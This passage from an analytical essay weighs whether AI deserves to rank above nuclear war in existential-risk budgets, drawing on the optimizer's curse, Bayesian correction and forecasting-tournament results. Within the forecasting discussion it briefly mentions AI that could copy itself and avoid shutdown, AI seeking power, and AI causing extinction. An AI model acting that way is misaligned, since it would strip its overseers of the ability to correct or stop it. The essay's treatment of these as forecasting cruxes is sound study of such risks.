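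Jack_S, another commenter, finds this implausible because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers in China, whose ideas have different origins, would all have had to accept the mistake regardless of the arguments. Jack_S also says that several people identified AI as a danger independently, often long before anyone ranked hazards or gave numbers.

Both accounts are probably partly true. Some estimators plainly copied one another, as earlier sections described, but people can also adopt a belief from others because the case for it is good. So we can't judge how good the case was from who influenced whom.

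A better check is to have new people make the estimate. If AI came first because of a chance overestimate, people who didn't share that error should put its risk much lower. The tournament's superforecasters did, although they roughly agreed with Ord about nuclear weapons. The curse would produce this kind of change. But their figure for AI was 26 times lower than his, not 60,000 times, and AI stayed first. The check is imperfect because the tournament's figure covers only extinction and some participants started from Ord's numbers.

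### Whether a power law is a fair starting point

titotal chose a power law because many measures of danger roughly follow one, including deaths in wars and terrorist attacks and the energy of asteroid impacts. The exponent is usually between 2 and 3. But these patterns compare large and small events of the same kind. They don't establish how the danger varies between different kinds of hazard, such as asteroids and AI, as titotal acknowledges.

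Power laws can also fail outside the range of the data. In *Eight reasons*, titotal extends the pattern from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to a death toll equal to the whole human population, and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises against taking that figure seriously, because it extends the trend seven orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

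The model's starting assumptions also make serious threats very rare. Under its power law, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%. A list of 100 threats therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing even one. Jack_S objects more generally that the model almost rules out highly dangerous threats before anyone looks at the evidence, and that it has no step in which evidence changes an estimate.

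This assumption is severe, since it implies that only about one list in ten would contain any threat as dangerous as supervolcanoes, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000.

titotal says that the minimum probability has no effect on the size of the curse. That holds only while the estimates stay well below 100%. No one can overestimate a true probability of 1 in 1,000 by more than a factor of 1,000. If real threats are typically more dangerous than the model assumes, a 60,000-fold overestimate becomes impossible for many of them.

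The milder settings in titotal's reply to dan.pandori are easier to defend. With errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude and an exponent of 1.5, the threats in one run differed by seven orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate across many runs was still more than 100-fold. Dividing Ord's figure for AI by 100 gives 1 in 1,000, the same as his figure for nuclear war. So AI's first place could be in doubt even if the headline result is far too large.

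### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". These methods start from a prior, a view of how dangerous hazards usually are before anyone studies a particular one. They then move each estimate towards the prior, the more uncertain ones furthest.

The arithmetic is simplest in powers of ten. Let *x* be the exponent of the estimate, so that 1 in 10 has an *x* of −1, and let *s* be the standard deviation of its error. Let *m* be the exponent at the middle of the prior, and *t* the prior's spread. If both follow bell curves on this scale, the corrected exponent is

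*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

Ord's estimates are 10⁻¹ for AI and 10⁻³ for nuclear war. This example gives them invented errors of 2 and 0.5 orders of magnitude, and uses a prior centred on 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the prior has a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the correction leaves the AI estimate at 36% of its original distance from the middle of the prior, measured on a log scale, and the nuclear war estimate at 90%. The corrected values are about 10^−3.6 for AI and 10^−3.2 for nuclear war, so nuclear war ranks higher. With a spread of 2, they are about 10^−3.0 and 10^−3.1, and AI ranks higher again.

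The next table restates these results as odds and adds two variations. One replaces the invented errors with the spreads of the tournament's forecasts, and the other uses a less reassuring prior.

| Middle of prior | Prior spread | Error for AI | Error for nuclear war | AI corrected | Nuclear war corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
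| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 1,000 |

The gap between AI and nuclear war is much smaller than Ord's hundredfold gap in every row, but nuclear war ranks above AI in only one. With the invented errors and a prior centred on 1 in 100,000, the order changes at a spread of about 1.9. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the right spread is 1.5 or 2.

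The middle of the prior is just as hard to justify. Jim Buhler, commenting on titotal's post, points out that someone comparing health charities can look up how effective such charities usually are, and so has reason to doubt a surprisingly good result. Existential hazards have no similar record. A modest-sounding figure isn't necessarily a neutral starting point either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because 1% would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

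The corrected figures are also medians, and a risk budget should arguably be based on averages. Someone who thinks a hazard is equally likely to have a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000 should act as if it were about 1 in 20. In the row where nuclear war leads, AI's corrected probability has a median of 1 in 3,600 but an average of about 1 in 110, because of the small chance that AI is very dangerous. The average for nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000. AI would therefore rank first by average, though its average depends on the exact shape of the curve at its upper end, which is the part people know least about.

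Estimators in other fields make such corrections. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, cut its estimate of the benefits of deworming children by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. titotal could find no similar adjustment in existential risk estimates. But forecasters may already have lowered their answers because extinction seems unlikely in general, and correcting those answers again would count the same doubt twice. Ord doesn't report a raw figure and a separate adjustment, so it is hard to tell how much correction his 1 in 10 still needs.

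### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI existential risk. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with the frequency of similar past events, a reliable theory, or personal judgement. They say only judgement is available for AI, and they call probabilities based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers".

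Asteroids are an exception because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming.

They think a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to choose the higher figure.

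These are strong reasons to distrust AI's exact share of the total, but weaker reasons to move AI down the ranking, because most of them apply to the other hazards too. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics have never caused extinction either, and estimates of the chance that they would also depend largely on judgement. The forecaster who never goes below 1% would give AI and nuclear war the same figure if both risks were really below 1%, even when the risk from AI was higher.

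One reader of the essay points out that AI differs from other hazards in having no natural baseline for estimating its risk. An estimate of asteroid risk can describe what would happen if nobody tried to deflect asteroids, but companies already try to make AI systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the technology and still give very different probabilities because they assume different amounts of safety work.

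Beard and colleagues also criticize current methods, but they want better numbers instead of none. They found that every method they reviewed has a serious weakness, and that researchers keep citing poor estimates when better ones exist. For AI, they recommend replacing simple surveys with structured exercises such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They also praise the IPCC for reporting how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are. Doing the same in a risk budget would show readers that the estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids rest on very different evidence.

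Beard and colleagues make the main argument against abandoning the numbers, which is that people have to decide which risks to work on and which to accept in exchange for others. Someone who won't state a probability still has to make those choices, and the choices imply a view of how the hazards compare. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a comparison themselves when they observe that governments reasonably don't worry much about alien invasions. Narayanan and Kapoor have no past invasions to count and no theory of alien behaviour, yet they are confident that the risk belongs near the bottom.

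Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that help across a wide range of possible AI risks, including a negligible one. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. Another reader answered that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding what a government may impose on people, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

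Scott Alexander has defended rough numbers because even a guess contains information. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion. titotal replies that a country's population has natural limits, whereas a very small probability can be wrong by almost any factor. This is a good reason to give the figure for AI a wide range, but AI still needs to be compared with other hazards. Leaving it out because its probability is too uncertain means, in practice, treating that probability as zero.

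## Why forecasters disagree, and whose forecasts have held up

Forecasters can disagree about how likely extinction is and still agree about its most likely cause. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Because these gaps are similar in size, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction on both the specialists' and the superforecasters' figures.

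The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. This holds in percentage points, with gaps for extinction of about 2.6 for AI and 0.5 for nuclear war. But the same proportional disagreement produces a bigger gap in percentage points when the risk is larger.

The groups did disagree about which hazard was most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The specialists put AI first and the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, because the specialists' estimate was more than five times the superforecasters' for AI but only twice theirs for nuclear weapons.

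Participants who worried about one hazard tended to worry about the others. A general belief about how fragile the world is would explain this. One commenter on the institute's announcement suspects that temperament is the cause, and suggested giving the participants a personality test. Either could raise all of a person's estimates without changing how the hazards rank.

### Why months of debate changed so few minds

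Karger and colleagues argue that participants in the tournament may have failed to persuade one another because, instead of weighing the evidence methodically, people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

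That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable than people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. But Karger and colleagues also found that the same believers overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts for AI would be, which is harder to explain this way.

Several participants gave more practical reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and the teammates' notes seemed hastily written. Another participant doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Another commenter said that 51% of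 the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that better discussion would also have failed.

### The 2023 follow-up

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. It found the concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

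Existential catastrophe here meant only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI that ruled a large and productive human population forever would not count.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
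| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups ended almost as far apart as they began, and not all of the changes in their estimates came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

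Both groups expected powerful AI, which the project defined as AI that outdoes people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

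These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both starting points are hard to test before 2100.

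The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. "Severe harm" in the table includes a halving of the population and widespread misery as well as extinction, so the 30% and 40% aren't comparable with the figures for 2100. Even so, many of the sceptics seem to have thought that AI would cause serious trouble eventually, but not this century.

### The questions that might change their minds

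The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100 the most. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance that some event happens. If it happened, she would drop to 6.2%, and if not, she would rise to 29.7%:

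0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even the answer to this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

The two groups mostly expected different evidence to change their minds. For the concerned participants, it was chiefly evidence about progress in aligning AI with human aims, while for the sceptics it was chiefly evidence about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from near-term economic effects or progress on many AI capabilities. Both expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague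 could have noticed something new, but it also means that a group can keep a view partly because its members see one another keeping it.

The project asked only about AI, so it doesn't rank AI against other hazards. Compared with Ord's 0.1% estimate for nuclear war, the sceptics' 0.12% for AI would make the two risks about equal, and the concerned group's 20% would make AI 200 times as dangerous. The sceptics' figure probably understates AI's risk relative to nuclear war when compared with Ord's estimate. People who give low estimates for AI tend to give low estimates for other hazards too, so the sceptics might well have put nuclear war below 0.1%.

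### How the choice of experts affects the ranking

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement who quotes the tournament report. AI risk has been a leading concern of that movement for years, so the high attendance among experts could have inflated their estimates of AI risk.

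The organisers had also looked for experts at organisations that work on existential risk. Williams reports that the 14 biorisk specialists included eight graduate students and one professor, and she warns against treating them as representative of their field. Another commenter argued that it is odd for an expert to join a months-long tournament about the end of the world, whereas superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments anyway. The experts who signed up may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

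This selection could explain much of the experts' greater concern. It doesn't explain why AI ranks first for extinction, because the superforecasters, few of whom had been to a meetup, also ranked it first. Selection may matter more for the lesser catastrophe, where only the experts ranked AI above nuclear weapons.

The experts' ranking also differed from the one common in effective altruism. Ord rates engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, and commenters were surprised that the tournament's forecasters tended to rate nuclear war higher.

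Attending a meetup may not have changed anyone's mind, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to go. Comparing rankings by experts who had attended with rankings by those who hadn't would be a better test than the percentages alone.

### Whether the best predictors of other people still put AI first

Hadshar shows that the participants who predicted one another's answers most accurately (those with the best reciprocal scores) gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. The last column of the table shows the risk of extinction divided by the risk of catastrophe.

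| Forecasts for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied share of catastrophes that kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| All AI specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Top fifth of AI specialists (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |

The top superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was almost as likely as their colleagues did. They seem to have differed mainly in thinking that such a catastrophe was less likely to kill everyone.

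Hadshar gives the top scorers' figures only for AI, so we can't be sure whether they ranked AI first. The top-scoring superforecasters very probably did for extinction. They put the risk from AI at 0.088%, while superforecasters as a whole put the risk from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, and people with high scores tended to give lower figures for every hazard. If the top scorers' nuclear estimate was lower by the same factor as their AI estimate, it was about 0.017%, and their AI figure was still five times as high, as it was for superforecasters overall. For catastrophe, they probably still ranked nuclear weapons first, because AI would have come first only if their nuclear figure was less than half of the 4% that superforecasters gave overall. Five specialists are too few to support a similar guess.

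These scores may also be a poor measure of judgement. People often assume that others think as they do, and a forecaster who does so will score well if her own view is common and badly if it isn't, whichever view is right. The strong believers in AI risk who overestimated other people's forecasts may have spent too much time among people who agreed with them. Misjudging opinion for that reason wouldn't necessarily make them poor judges of AI.

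### How the first forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

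| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, since faster progress in AI raises all four together. Treating them as a single result would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1, whereas multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would favour them by about 65 to 1.

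Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid progress, in addition to knowledge of the subject.

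The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, though it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

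The resolved questions also covered nuclear and biological weapons, but the Forecasting Research Institute highlights no surprises there like those in AI and climate technology. One question was whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. The median forecasts were 1.5% for superforecasters, 2% for nuclear specialists and 3.3% for general experts on existential risk, according to the institute's account of the nuclear forecasts. No such event occurred, and every group had correctly expected the number of nuclear-armed countries to stay at nine.

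Superforecasters expected too many warheads. Their median forecast was 12,700 for 2024, rising to 12,900 by 2030, but SIPRI counted about 12,187 in January 2026 and says the total is still falling. The only nuclear specialist who answered that question gave 9,949, which looks more like an estimate of military stockpiles, excluding retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

### How far accuracy bears on the order

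Two years without nuclear use provide very little evidence about which nuclear forecasts are better. A forecaster who put the chance of nuclear use at 1.5% gave the actual outcome a 98.5% chance, and one who said 3.3% gave it 96.7%, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.02. Nearly 60 such outcomes would be needed to match the evidence from the AI benchmarks, even if all the benchmarks are counted as a single result. Because AI changes every year, checking short-run forecasts can uncover mistakes about AI long before it uncovers equally large mistakes about nuclear war.

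Forecasters who underestimated progress in AI probably also underestimated how soon very powerful AI would arrive, and correcting that mistake alone would raise their estimate of AI risk further above that of nuclear risk. But benchmark scores don't measure how dangerous powerful AI would be, which is what the sceptics and the concerned disagreed about in the 2023 project. Both groups already thought such AI likely by 2100, so expecting it sooner might not bring them much closer to agreement.

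None of this shows that any group's long-range views deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. They probably didn't rank the hazards very differently either, though the institute tested each hazard separately and didn't compare rankings.

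Results from outside the tournament are no more decisive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that some of the strongest performers in Scott Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest, including Metaculus and the group Samotsvety, have given higher estimates for AI catastrophe or extinction than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that these are only a few cases, chosen partly because they stood out.

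More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but again only on when AI arrives, not on what it does. Superforecasters rate AI a greater extinction risk than nuclear weapons because they think an AI catastrophe is more likely to go on to kill everyone. That judgement is even harder to test, because forecasts of it can't be scored unless a catastrophe happens.

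### Later panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel on AI, which includes AI experts and superforecasters. In the panel's ninth survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members and the public estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that a catastrophe from any source kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the chance that AI directly causes such a catastrophe.

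Dividing a person's second answer by their first gives AI's share of the risk in that person's view. This avoids a problem with the 2022 expert figures, which mix different groups' answers. The word "directly" probably excludes a nuclear war that two countries fight over AI, so AI's share would be lower than if each catastrophe were attributed to whatever enabled it.

If AI accounted for more than half of the total risk, it would be the largest source. If it accounted for less, nuclear weapons or pandemics could still be larger. Either finding would apply to the risk of mass death, not extinction.
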